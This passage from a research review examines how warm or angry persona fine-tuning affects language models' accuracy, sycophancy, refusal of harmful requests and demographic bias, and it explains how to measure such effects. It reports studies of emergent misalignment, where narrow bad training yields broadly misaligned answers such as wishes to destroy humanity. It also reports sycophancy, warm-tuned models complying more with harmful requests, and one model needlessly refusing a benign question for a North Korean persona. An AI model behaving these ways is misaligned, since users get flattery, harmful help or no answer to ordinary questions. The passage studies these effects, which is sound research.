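| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), warm replies | −2 | −5 | −9 |

The average loss is 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data (long, meandering chats) and the tests (single factual questions). In their explanation, training on the chats makes the model lose some of its skill at the tests.

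This seriously challenges the Oxford result for small models but doesn't overturn it for larger ones. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on models with at least 32 billion weights, and Shi and colleagues trained nothing above 8 billion. Llama-8B was also the only model in the Oxford study with a clear loss of general knowledge. It seems quite possible that fine-tuning itself causes most of the harm in small models and warmth causes most of it in large ones. The amount of training may matter too, since a model can forget more when trained on ten times as many conversations.

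The neutral control also has a weakness, because it was trained on ChatGPT's original replies, while the warm models were trained on replies that a language model had rewritten. If the rewriting improved weak replies, it could have offset real harm from the warmth.

Some of the evidence from Shi and colleagues supports the Oxford study. When they gave GPT-4o-mini a warm system prompt, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because they didn't train the model. The same prompt had mixed effects on Llama-3.1-8B. Its mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt encouraged it to show its reasoning, but its medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 22%.

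The sycophancy results are weak evidence on whether training models to be warm makes them more sycophantic. Before any fine-tuning, the three models already gave the sycophantic answer at least 93% of the time on this test, so there was little room for an increase.

Shi and colleagues also tested models without warmth training by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to factual questions. The unmodified Llama's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering, but its score on an honesty test rose. So an ordinary assistant can also give an emotional user worse answers, for reasons other than flattery. Researchers who test only warm models on emotional messages would wrongly attribute all of these effects to the persona.

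### Agreeable personas set by a prompt

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) also supports a link between a friendly manner and sycophancy, but in models given personas through prompts rather than training. It tested 13 small open models with personas that varied in agreeableness. In nine of them, more agreeable personas were significantly more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B. The other four didn't show this pattern. One was sycophantic 100% of the time whatever its persona, and in GPT-OSS 20B more agreeable personas tended to be less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.48.

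*FIGS* (2026) tested eight of the newest models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, without any special persona and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made them worse at acknowledging users' feelings. In a smaller test, this still happened with two of four models when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth. The trade-off between warmth and accuracy therefore seems to run in both directions, at least when developers rely only on a short instruction.

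### Do warm models refuse less?

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether warm models refuse fewer harmful requests. On AdvBench, a collection of such requests, the warm and original models refused at similar rates.

Cheung and Yang (2026) got a very different result in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned four small models on several datasets, using 1,431 examples from each, and then gave the models 300 harmful requests in ten categories. The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with, by their measure. The "Lahnala-style" data is a set of empathetic dialogues processed as in an earlier study, and the last row uses PersonaFuse dialogues in which the user is disagreeable.

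| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 59.7 | 36.7 | 94.3 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.0 | 88.3 | 59.0 | 89.7 |
| ESConv | 55.3 | 44.3 | 41.0 | 84.7 |
| Lahnala-style | 78.0 | 83.7 | 79.3 | 88.7 |
| PersonaFuse, disagreeable users | 36.0 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.3 |

Training on EmpatheticDialogues raised compliance in three of the four models, by 22 to 35 percentage points. The exception, Llama, already complied with 94% of requests before the training, so it had almost no room to get worse. Cheung and Yang attribute this high initial rate to minimal safety training. They may have used the version that had only been pre-trained, since the name they give lacks the "Instruct" that Meta adds to the names of its assistant models.

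The two studies probably disagree mainly because their training data differed. About a sixth of the Oxford conversations were refusals, so the models were trained on many examples of declining warmly. The listeners in EmpatheticDialogues have no reason to refuse anything, so training a model only on such dialogues gives it practice in going along with people.

Cheung and Yang also trained their models much more heavily, with a learning rate 20 times higher, adapters of rank 32 instead of 8, and up to five passes through the data instead of two. Heavier training erases more of what a model learned before, including when to refuse. In a later experiment, they kept the same settings but trained on warm rewrites in the Oxford style, and compliance rose in only two of the four models. This suggests that both the data and the settings matter.

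The studies also scored replies differently. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o judged the AdvBench replies, and the researchers compared its judgements with human ones. Cheung and Yang used a program that looks for about 30 phrases, such as "I cannot", and counts a reply as compliance if it finds none of them. If a model trained on EmpatheticDialogues answered a harmful request with "Oh no, what happened?", the program would count that as compliance even though the reply gives no help. It would also count "I'm sorry" followed by harmful instructions as a refusal, and warm models apologise a lot. The rates in the table could therefore be too high or too low, though many replies would have to be misclassified to produce a rise of 35 points.

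Their experiment has no neutral control either. Earlier research found that fine-tuning on harmless, unemotional data can also weaken refusals, so empathy may not have caused the rise in compliance. The PersonaFuse row shows that fine-tuning at these settings doesn't always increase compliance. But a language model wrote the PersonaFuse replies and crowd workers wrote those in EmpatheticDialogues, so the two datasets differ in far more than the user's personality. Cheung and Yang also chose the subset with disagreeable users after testing ten PersonaFuse subsets on Llama with the same harmful requests, so Llama's improvement is the least convincing of the four.

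The two results are compatible. Light training on varied replies, including refusals, did not make the Oxford models less safe, but heavy training on purely sympathetic replies apparently does make small models less safe. A company that cheaply builds a companion app by fine-tuning a small model on a public empathy dataset would be much closer to the second case.

### Emergent misalignment

Neither the Oxford training data nor EmpatheticDialogues was written to teach false beliefs or dangerous advice. Training effects spread beyond what the data was meant to teach more dramatically in emergent misalignment, where researchers have found that training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

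In the original insecure-code experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that about 20% of the answers were misaligned, ranging from misogyny to a wish to destroy humanity. Later experiments produced similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

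One explanation, which builds on the persona selection account of Marks and colleagues, is that training shifts a shared character. If $c$ stands for a character that the model can simulate, the probability of reply $y$ to message $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

Training a model on insecure code can make such code more likely by changing how every character writes code, or by raising the probability $p(c)$ of characters who would write it anyway, such as malicious or careless ones. The second change also affects the model's answers to every other question.

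Suppose that a model gives a malicious character 1% of the weight and a helpful one 99%, and that the malicious one is ten times as likely to write each insecure reply. If training updated these weights by the rules of probability, two such replies would multiply the odds by 100, from 1:99 to 100:99, and the malicious character would have just over half the weight. Real training doesn't follow these rules exactly, but the example shows how a small amount of narrow data could have a broad effect.

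Some experiments on models' internal activations support the idea. Drake and Eberstadt found a "misalignment" direction by comparing a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers, much as one finds a steering vector for anger. When they added this direction to another model that had only its pre-training in common with the first, 2.8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

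The character seems to be only partly shared, however. Drake and Eberstadt extracted a direction for each of four kinds of bad training data and adjusted for activations varying more in some directions than in others. The directions for insecure code and bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs were at 0.12 or below. If any bad data brought out the same "evil" character, these similarities would have been much higher.

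Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that their results may have a similar cause: warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, and people tell white lies to be kind. A model that learned from such conversations might connect a comforting tone with being less truthful.

*Cross-Format Elicitation of Underlying Emotions in Large Language Models*, a course poster by Khan and Qin at Harvard, tested how far anger spreads beyond the training data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 600 conversations in which the assistant was angry and the user was not. When all the training conversations were about mathematics, a judge model rated the replies 97 out of 100 for anger on mathematics questions and 93 on general knowledge questions. Anger learned in chat also appeared in stories and blog posts, though less in HTML code. Khan and Qin measured only anger, so their results don't show whether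 an angry model also becomes less accurate or less safe.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Even if LoRA can store only a limited change, it had more side effects than full fine-tuning in one case. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with both methods, using the same data and number of steps. With a rank-32 adapter, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which was about the same as for a model trained on secure code.

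The share of misaligned answers fell as adapter rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, with a single training run at each rank. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the skill of writing insecure code, so it relies on the misaligned character that the model already has. Full fine-tuning can learn the skill without changing that character.

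That explanation is tentative. At a given learning rate, higher-rank adapters also learned the task more thoroughly, so rank may not be the cause. In one of five repeat runs, the LoRA model wasn't misaligned at all. The pattern didn't appear in Qwen models with 7 or 14 billion weights, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

Full fine-tuning isn't safe in general either. When the training data was bad medical advice, 25% of answers were misaligned with LoRA and 22% with full fine-tuning. The result may differ from the one for insecure code because bad advice is openly harmful, whereas the flaws in the insecure code examples are unstated. Emotional training data is more like the bad advice, because an angry reply is openly angry. So a developer probably can't avoid drift in an angry persona by switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning. Similarly, in the Oxford study, GPT-4o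 made more errors after warmth training, and it was the only one of the five models whose weights could all change during training.

### Persona-model collapse

In the shared-character account, harmful fine-tuning changes which character the model plays but not its ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that it also damages this ability, which would make the model worse at keeping characters distinct and consistent.

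The experiment covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, each in three versions: the base model, one trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. Prompts told every version to play 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to answer 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered each question ten times. The personas came from prompts, not fine-tuning, so the experiment measures how fine-tuning affects later role-play.

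After training on insecure code, the characters became more extreme. GPT-4o's characters chose 0 or 5 in 19% of answers before training and 73% afterwards. They also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measured consistency as

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}}$$

where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average standard deviation of a character's repeated answers to the same question. $R$ fell by 75% on average, which means that the spread of the answers roughly quadrupled.

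The models could still follow instructions. GPT-4o got 300 out of 300 answers right on a simple lookup task with the same answer format, and none of the four models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on MMLU. In one Qwen model, Costa and Vicente also examined the activations for 1,000 character prompts. They counted how many directions the characters effectively varied along, using

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

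where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. If the characters varied equally in ten directions, $PR$ would be 10, and if all the variation were in one direction, it would be 1. In the final layer, the figure for the insecure-code model was 10.5% below the base model's, and about 7 points of that drop were specific to the insecure code. A simple shift of every character towards evil wouldn't change $PR$ at all. But averaged over all 94 layers, the difference from the secure-code model was only half a point, so the internal evidence for collapse is fairly thin.

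The secure-code models are more relevant to emotional personas because their training data was harmless. Their consistency fell by 60%, and GPT-4o's characters chose 0 or 5 in 48% of answers, up from 19%. Some of this may be damage from heavy training, especially in the smaller Qwen model, whose coherence score on open questions fell from 99 to 46 out of 100. But GPT-4o's characters became more erratic even though its coherence stayed at 98.

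Costa and Vicente didn't train any model on emotional text. But if ordinary fine-tuning can make a model's characters cruder and less stable than the base model's, training a model to be angry may do the same when a researcher prompts it to play an elderly Catholic or a young Muslim. A difference between those two characters could be partly noise, so the researcher should ask each question several times and also test a control model.

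## How to measure a persona's effect across demographic groups

Suppose a company trains a model to be angry and wants to know whether the training made it treat some demographic groups worse than others. The company needs to run the same test on the angry model and the base model, with enough varied prompts to tell a real change from noise.

### Building the experiment

1. **Choose the prompts.** If the aim is equal treatment, the right answer shouldn't depend on who is asking. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, studied how user profiles affect models' answers on tests of emotional understanding. Nine people reviewed every question, and the researchers dropped any question that at least 20% of them thought could reasonably have different answers for different groups. That left 33 of the 42 questions in one test.
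2. **Change one attribute at a time.** Everything else in the prompt stays the same, word for word. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, prompted four models to react to each news headline as 12 different personas, covering every combination of two genders, three races and two ages.
3. **Use several wordings.** In the prompting study by Luz de Araujo and Roth, the "Black" persona ranked 79th of 193 settings for overall bias and the "African American" persona 174th. A study that used only one of these labels could have reached a very different conclusion.
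4. **Repeat each prompt.** AlDahoul and colleagues ran each prompt six times, with the answer options in every possible order, and kept a rating only if at least four runs agreed. Researchers should report how many answers such a rule removes for each group and model, since the remaining ones may not be typical.
5. **Test the base model, the persona model and a control adapter.** The persona and the control each need several training runs, because even 10,000 answers from one adapter are evidence about only one adapter.

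Personas set by a prompt need a control too, since any change of wording can affect a model's answers. In 2024, Luz de Araujo and Roth introduced control personas for this purpose, testing "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it alongside 162 ordinary personas. The paraphrases mean roughly the same thing, so differences in the model's answers across them show how sensitive it is to wording.

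The ordinary personas varied more than the controls in every model and on every dataset. For GPT-3.5, the best and worst personas were 38.56 percentage points apart on TruthfulQA. But 162 personas will usually have a wider range than 30, even if only wording matters, so comparing standard deviations is fairer than comparing ranges.

### The difference of differences

If $f$ is the error rate, the effect of training on the gap between groups A and B is

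$$D = (f^{A}_{\text{tuned}} - f^{A}_{\text{base}}) - (f^{B}_{\text{tuned}} - f^{B}_{\text{base}})$$

Here is a hypothetical example:

| | Base model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors for group A | 12% | 26% | +14 points |
| Errors for group B | 10% | 18% | +8 points |
| Gap | 2 points | 8 points | +6 points |

Training made the model worse for both groups and widened the gap between them from 2 points to 8. Someone who tested only the tuned model might attribute the whole 8-point gap to training. If the base model's gap had been 12 points, the same 8-point gap would mean that training had narrowed it.

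*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that models ranked demographic groups by expertise in largely the same order before and after instruction training.

Comparison with a control model separates the persona's effect from the effect of training in general. If the control model's error rates were 20% for group A and 15% for group B, its gap would be 5 points. Training in general would then account for 3 points of the widening, and the persona for the other 3.

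Researchers should report both gaps as well as $D$, because $D$ alone doesn't show whether the gap changed direction. Fang and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to ignore irrelevant details about users. Its accuracy gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users went from 5.5 points to −2.3, so $D$ was −7.8 points. The gap shrank but now favoured the other group.

### Why repeated prompts are not independent

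Suppose that the tuned model in the example gave 500 answers for each group, with 130 errors for group A and 90 for group B. A chi-square test compares each observed count $O$ with the count $E$ that one would expect if the groups had the same error rate:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

The expected counts are 110 errors and 390 correct answers per group, so $\chi^2$ is 9.3. If the groups had the same error rate, a value at least this large would occur about 0.2% of the time.

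That calculation assumes 500 independent answers, but the researcher may have written 50 questions in ten wordings each. If the model makes the same mistake in all ten wordings, the 40 extra errors for group A could come from four questions. By chance alone, four questions on which the groups' results differ would all go against the same group one time in eight, so the evidence would be much weaker than the chi-square test suggests.

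For this reason, AlDahoul and colleagues treated their chi-square tests as exploratory and relied on a cluster bootstrap. This method draws headlines at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each headline together, and repeats the analysis on the new sample. The spread of the results over 1,000 rounds shows how much the estimate depends on which headlines happened to be in the study.

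Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* for a legal test of 1,000 questions, which they made by rewording 66 scenarios.

### Regression

Regression can estimate the effects of several attributes at once. AlDahoul and colleagues used ordinal logistic regression, which suits ordered categories such as negative, neutral and positive. For a rating $y$ and a boundary $k$ between two categories, it assumes

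$$\log \frac{P(y > k)}{P(y \le k)} = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots - \theta_k$$

Each $x_i$ is 1 if the persona has a given attribute and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_k$ sets the position of the boundary. The number $e^{\beta_i}$ is an odds ratio. If two-thirds of the ratings for the reference group are above a boundary, the odds are 2 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.5 would make the odds for the other group 1 to 1, so half the ratings for that group would be above the boundary. The method assumes the same odds ratio at every boundary, which wasn't true of all the ratings in this study.

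Fang and colleagues used mixed-effects regression, which adds a separate term $u_q$ for each question $q$ to allow for some questions being harder than others. One could estimate the difference of differences in the same way:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{error})}{P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 T + \beta_3 AT + u_q$$

$A$ is 1 for group A, $T$ is 1 for the tuned model, and $\beta_3$ measures how much more the training affected group A than group B. If we ignore $u_q$, training in the earlier example multiplied the odds of an error by 2.6 for group A and 2.0 for group B, so $e^{\beta_3}$ is 2.6/2.0 = 1.3.

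The term $u_q$ doesn't account for some questions separating the groups more than others, so a careful study would add a term that does. Mixed-effects models can also give unstable estimates. AlDahoul and colleagues avoided them for this reason, because some language models gave every persona the same rating on most headlines.

A gap between two groups can grow in percentage points but shrink as an odds ratio, or the reverse. If the error rate rises from 20% to 32% for one group and from 10% to 20% for another, the gap widens from 10 percentage points to 12, but the odds ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.88.

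When AlDahoul and colleagues told prompted models that a headline was false, the racial gap on one of Llama's ratings grew as an odds ratio but shrank as an absolute difference, from 0.32 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 2, because nearly all the ratings had moved close to the top. The absolute difference matters more for most purposes, since it shows how many people would get a different answer.

### Many comparisons and null results

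A study that tests many groups and behaviours will find some differences by chance. AlDahoul and colleagues found that 281 of their 368 usable estimates of demographic effects were significant at the usual 5% threshold, whereas about 18 would be expected by chance if the models treated every persona alike.

There are three common corrections for $m$ tests:

- **Bonferroni** divides the threshold by $m$, so each test has to reach $0.05/m$.
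- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with $0.05/m$, $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first failure. Like Bonferroni, it limits the chance of even one false finding.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. It limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones.

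With p-values of 0.005, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, one result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, two after Holm and three after Benjamini–Hochberg. In the main study, 222 of the effects remained significant after Holm and 276 after Benjamini–Hochberg, so chance can't explain the overall pattern.

The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof of equality. In the worked example, with 500 independent answers for each group and model, the 95% confidence interval for the 6-point widening runs from about −0.4 to 12.4 points. The interval includes zero, so the result isn't significant, but it also includes a widening of 12 points.

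The 8-point gap in the tuned model would be significant on its own. The difference of differences is harder to detect because it combines the noise in four error rates instead of two. The researcher would need about 1,170 independent answers for each group and model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point widening. Asking the same questions about both groups can reduce that number.

To show that two groups are treated equally, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, say 2 points, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −2 and 2.

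Researchers can also report how small an effect their test could detect. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) tested whether instruction training explains why a Llama model neglects race when a prompted persona combines two attributes. They estimated that training changed this neglect by 0.6 points, and reported that their test could detect a change of 5.9 points. This null result is informative because the neglect was already 10.8 points before instruction training, well above the change the test could detect.

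### Equal treatment or fidelity?

A gap between groups is a fault if the standard is equal treatment, as assumed so far. A researcher who simulates survey respondents instead wants fidelity, meaning that each simulated group answers as the real group does.

Treating groups equally can conflict with representing each group accurately. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared prompted personas with real respondents to Pew Research Center surveys. When asked how much they worried about paying their bills, 34% of the US public answered "a lot", 40% "a little" and 26% "not at all". Among people who earned at least $100,000, the figures were 12%, 43% and 45%. A model that gave the general public's answers for both groups would pass a test of equal treatment but misrepresent the high earners.

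They measured the distance between two sets of answers as

$$TV(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

which is the share of one group that would have to change its answers to match the other. For the bills question it is 0.22. GPT-4o-mini made high earners differ from the public in the right direction, but by 0.55, which is a caricature. On a question about job worries, it gave simulated Hispanic respondents exactly the same answers as the general public, although the real distance was 0.23. Even a perfect simulation wouldn't score zero against a small sample of real people. When the researchers split real groups defined by one attribute into random halves, the halves differed by 0.079 on average.

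The difference of differences still works under the fidelity standard if $f$ is the distance from the real group's answers. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) measured this kind of distance for each group and compared the smallest with the largest. Under this standard, a fair simulation is equally accurate for every group, even though its answers differ between groups.

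The choice of measure depends on what the model is for. A companion app should comfort users equally well whatever their religion, while a simulated panel should reproduce real disagreements between religious groups. AlDahoul and colleagues propose that deployed systems aim for equal emotional ratings across groups, but they don't claim that real groups react to news in the same way.

Equal treatment can also conflict with the facts. US draft law, for example, applies only to men. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. When the researchers prompted models to be unbiased, some correct answers became wrong. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might then deny it.

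*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models can often recognise such differences but use equal treatment as a shortcut. Its two-stage method, which first identifies the relevant difference and then makes the decision, improved the models' results. A persona study should therefore include both questions that call for a distinction and questions that don't. Otherwise, a model could improve its fairness score by treating all groups the same.

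### BBQ and the Equity Evaluation Corpus

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, has about 58,000 multiple-choice questions on 11 kinds of social bias. In one question, two people come into a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other in a wheelchair, and the model has to say who couldn't understand the discussion. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. Other versions of the question supply the information, to test whether the model follows a stereotype despite it.

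Luz de Araujo and Roth give the bias scores as

$$s_{\text{clear}} = 2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{named}}} - 1 \qquad\qquad s_{\text{ambiguous}} = (1 - \text{accuracy})\,s_{\text{clear}}$$

where $n_{\text{named}}$ is the number of answers that pick one of the people, $n_{\text{biased}}$ is the number of those that fit the stereotype, and the accuracy is for ambiguous questions. If a model picks someone 40 times and 30 of those answers fit the stereotype, the first score is 0.5. With 80% accuracy on ambiguous questions, the second is 0.1. A score of zero means no lean in either direction.

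Some models already score almost perfectly on BBQ, so for them it can detect harm from persona training but little improvement. A bigger problem is that an anxious persona might choose "not enough information" more often, which would make it look less biased on ambiguous questions but make it less accurate on clear ones. BBQ also varies only the people described in its questions, so it can't show whether the model treats its users equally.

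The Equity Evaluation Corpus (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018), which is more closely related to emotion, contains 8,640 short sentences, such as "Alonzo feels miserable", that vary the person's gender and race and the strength of the emotion. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate the intensity of the emotion from 1 to 100, then compared average ratings for sentences about men and women, and about African Americans and European Americans.

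Running this test on a base model and on the same model with an angry persona would show whether training made the model read more anger into one group's behaviour. Researchers should analyse each emotion separately, because a 5-point rise in anger and a 5-point fall in fear for sentences about women would average out to zero. The corpus doesn't cover age, religion or nationality, and it tests how a model interprets emotion, not how it speaks to people.

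Both tests need answers in a fixed format, and a model that ignores the format can look fair. On WinoBias, a test in which the model fills in a missing pronoun, Kumar and colleagues found that more than 99% of TinyLlama's answers were unusable. Male and female pronouns each made up less than 0.4% of its answers, so the gap between them was tiny. A model with an angry persona that answers with an insult instead of a number could look fair for the same reason.

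### Questionnaires, model judges and evaluation drift

Personality questionnaires are a poor way to check whether persona training worked. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, cite research showing that models' answers shift with minor rewording and don't predict their behaviour.

Training can also change how a model responds to the questionnaire itself. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on about 2,100 student essays labelled with their writers' Big Five traits. Across three versions of the questionnaire prompt, fine-tuning reduced the variation in the models' answers by about 15% to 33%.

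The steadier answers were not more accurate. Scoring each trait as high or low gives 32 possible personalities, and no fine-tuned model reproduced more than 3 of them. One model reproduced 3 without fine-tuning, and random guessing would get at least 3 right about 8% of the time. Rajput and colleagues trained each version only once and had no human ratings, but their result is a clear reason not to treat consistent answers as evidence of a successful persona.

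Evaluation drift here means a change in how the measurement works, not in the behaviour it is meant to measure. It can distort a demographic comparison if, for example, training makes the model answer one group's prompts more consistently than another's. The test format can also change the conclusion. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning generally reduced dialect bias when models rated texts one at a time, but increased it for some traits, including intelligence, when they compared two texts.

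Brennan and Cheong recommend measuring what a model does. For example, when a user disputes a correct answer, the researcher would record whether the model keeps to it and compare the result with a calm version of the same conversation. They also suggest scoring tone separately from substance, and changing only a gender cue to see whether the behaviour shifts. The researcher could then run the same test on the base, control and persona models.

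Researchers often use another language model to score the replies. If this judge always scores replies to group A 3 points too low, the error cancels in the difference of differences because it affects the base and tuned models equally. But if the judge rates an angry reply as ruder when the user is a woman, the error appears only in the tuned model's scores and looks like an effect of training. Researchers can hide the user's group from the judge where the reply doesn't reveal it, and compare the judge's scores with human scores separately for each group and model.

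## Differences between demographic personas when nothing is fine-tuned

Most studies of emotion and demographic groups use prompts or user profiles, without any fine-tuning. They show which associations a model has before any emotion training, and a developer who trains an angry or warm persona starts from these associations. These studies can't show what that training would add.

### Angry men and sad women

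The best-known result comes from *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024). The study told GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 to play a man or a woman and asked for the main emotion they would feel in each of 7,586 events. The events came from ISEAR, a collection of people's own accounts of emotional experiences. Both personas responded to every event, whether a man or a woman had originally described it. The table shows how often the models gave some of the most common answers.

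| Emotion | Playing a man | Playing a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |

The differences between personas ran in the same direction in all five models, but their size varied widely. The largest Llama model answered "anger" 3,270 times when assigned a male persona and 645 times when assigned a female one, while Mistral-7B showed the smallest differences.

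To find out whether this reflects real differences between men and women, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues limited one model, Llama2-13b, to the seven emotions in ISEAR and compared its answers with the emotions that people had reported. They give its precision $P$ (the share of its "anger" answers that were right) and its recall $R$ (the share of angry events that it labelled as anger). Dividing one by the other shows how much the model overuses a label:

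$$\frac{\text{times the model answered "anger"}}{\text{events that were really about anger}} = \frac{R}{P}$$

With the male persona, the model answered "anger" 1.8 times as often as it should have (0.93/0.51), compared with 0.6 times for the female persona. It answered "sadness" 2.1 times as often as it should have with the female persona, and about as often as it should have with the male persona.

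ISEAR can't show who gets angry more often in daily life, because the survey asked everyone to describe an event for each of the seven emotions. But it shows that the stereotype led the model to misjudge particular events. In one case, a woman reported feeling anger during a serious argument with someone dear to her. Llama2-7b attributed sadness to a woman in that situation and anger to a man.

### 110 nationalities

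Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with nationality in *From Anger to Joy*. They had four small models adopt the identity of a person from each of 110 countries (22 from each of the United Nations' five regional groups) and react to the ISEAR events.

The models attributed shame more often to people in the Asia-Pacific group, and fear, joy and disappointment more often to Africans. They attributed embarrassment and regret more often to Western Europeans, and frustration and disgust more often to Eastern Europeans. Most of these regional differences were statistically significant, but some varied by model. Gemma2-9B and GPT-4o-mini both linked shame and sadness to the Asia-Pacific group, while Llama3.2-3B stood out for attributing more frustration to Latin Americans, and Mistral-7B attributed more sorrow to them.

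Llama also refused to answer more often for Asia-Pacific personas (6.0% of the time) than for personas from other regions (3.3% to 3.8%). When given a North Korean persona, it refused to name an emotion for "Getting into a crowded bus". The other three models hardly ever refused, so a study that used only Llama could have mistaken a quirk of its safety training for a general pattern in how language models portray North Koreans.

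ISEAR records each respondent's country, so the models' answers could be compared with real answers from 16 countries. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was high everywhere for joy (85% to 98%) and fairly high for sadness (75% to 95%). It varied much more for anger (from 33% for Sweden to 66% for Malawi) and shame (from 20% for Australia and the United States to 65% for Malawi).

These accuracy figures measure only how many of the shameful events a model recognised as shameful. A model that predicts "shame" more often when it plays a Malawian than when it plays an American will score higher on shame for Malawi, even if it is no better at identifying Malawians' emotions. The samples are also small. If the 7,665 events were spread evenly, there would be about 68 per country and emotion, which gives a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points. The gap between Sweden and Malawi is too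 large to be sampling noise, but many of the smaller differences between countries could be.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues then added gender to the personas and reported that accuracy rose for men's anger and disgust and for women's sadness and fear, in line with gender stereotypes. These figures are hard to trust because accuracy on men's anger rose by exactly 5 points in 15 of the 16 countries, and so did accuracy on women's sadness. Separate groups of a few dozen events would almost never agree so closely, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

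### Personas that misread other people's emotions

A persona can also affect how a model interprets other people. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words without using the word itself. They then gave Llama 3.1 405B each scenario, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "As a Black woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is", and looked at which emotion word the model predicted next.

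With no persona, the model picked the exact word only 15% of the time from 135 options, many of them near-synonyms. When Okawa and colleagues sorted the words into six broad emotions, it picked the right emotion 87% of the time. It was more accurate with the persona of a man than a woman, a White person than a Black person, and someone with a high income or a good education than someone with a low income or little education.

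With Black personas, the model often mistook sadness for anger. Its "anger" answers were right about 81% of the time with White personas and 75% to 76% of the time with Black ones. With personas of low-income women, it often mistook other emotions for fear, and only 46% to 48% of its "fear" answers were right, compared with 53% to 57% for the other personas. It made both errors with the persona of a low-income Black woman, which had the lowest overall accuracy. The model also tended to label negative emotions as shame with an Asian persona and as guilt with a Hindu one. With a physically disabled persona, it answered "frustration" for 26.5% of all scenarios.

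Age and income changed more answers than gender did. The male and female personas disagreed on 419 of the 2,700 scenarios (16%), while high- and low-income personas disagreed on 26% and a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old on 30%. Some of this disagreement is probably harmless, since the count includes switches between close synonyms. Without control prompts that only reword the persona, it is also impossible to tell how many answers would have changed with any change of wording.

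Okawa and colleagues also asked 60 people to sort 135 of the scenarios into the six broad emotions. Like the model's personas, Black participants were more likely than others to interpret fear as anger, and women were more likely to interpret anger as fear. But women were more accurate than men overall among the human participants, whereas female personas were less accurate than male ones. The human sample included 16 Black participants and only two Asian ones, which is too few to conclude much about race.

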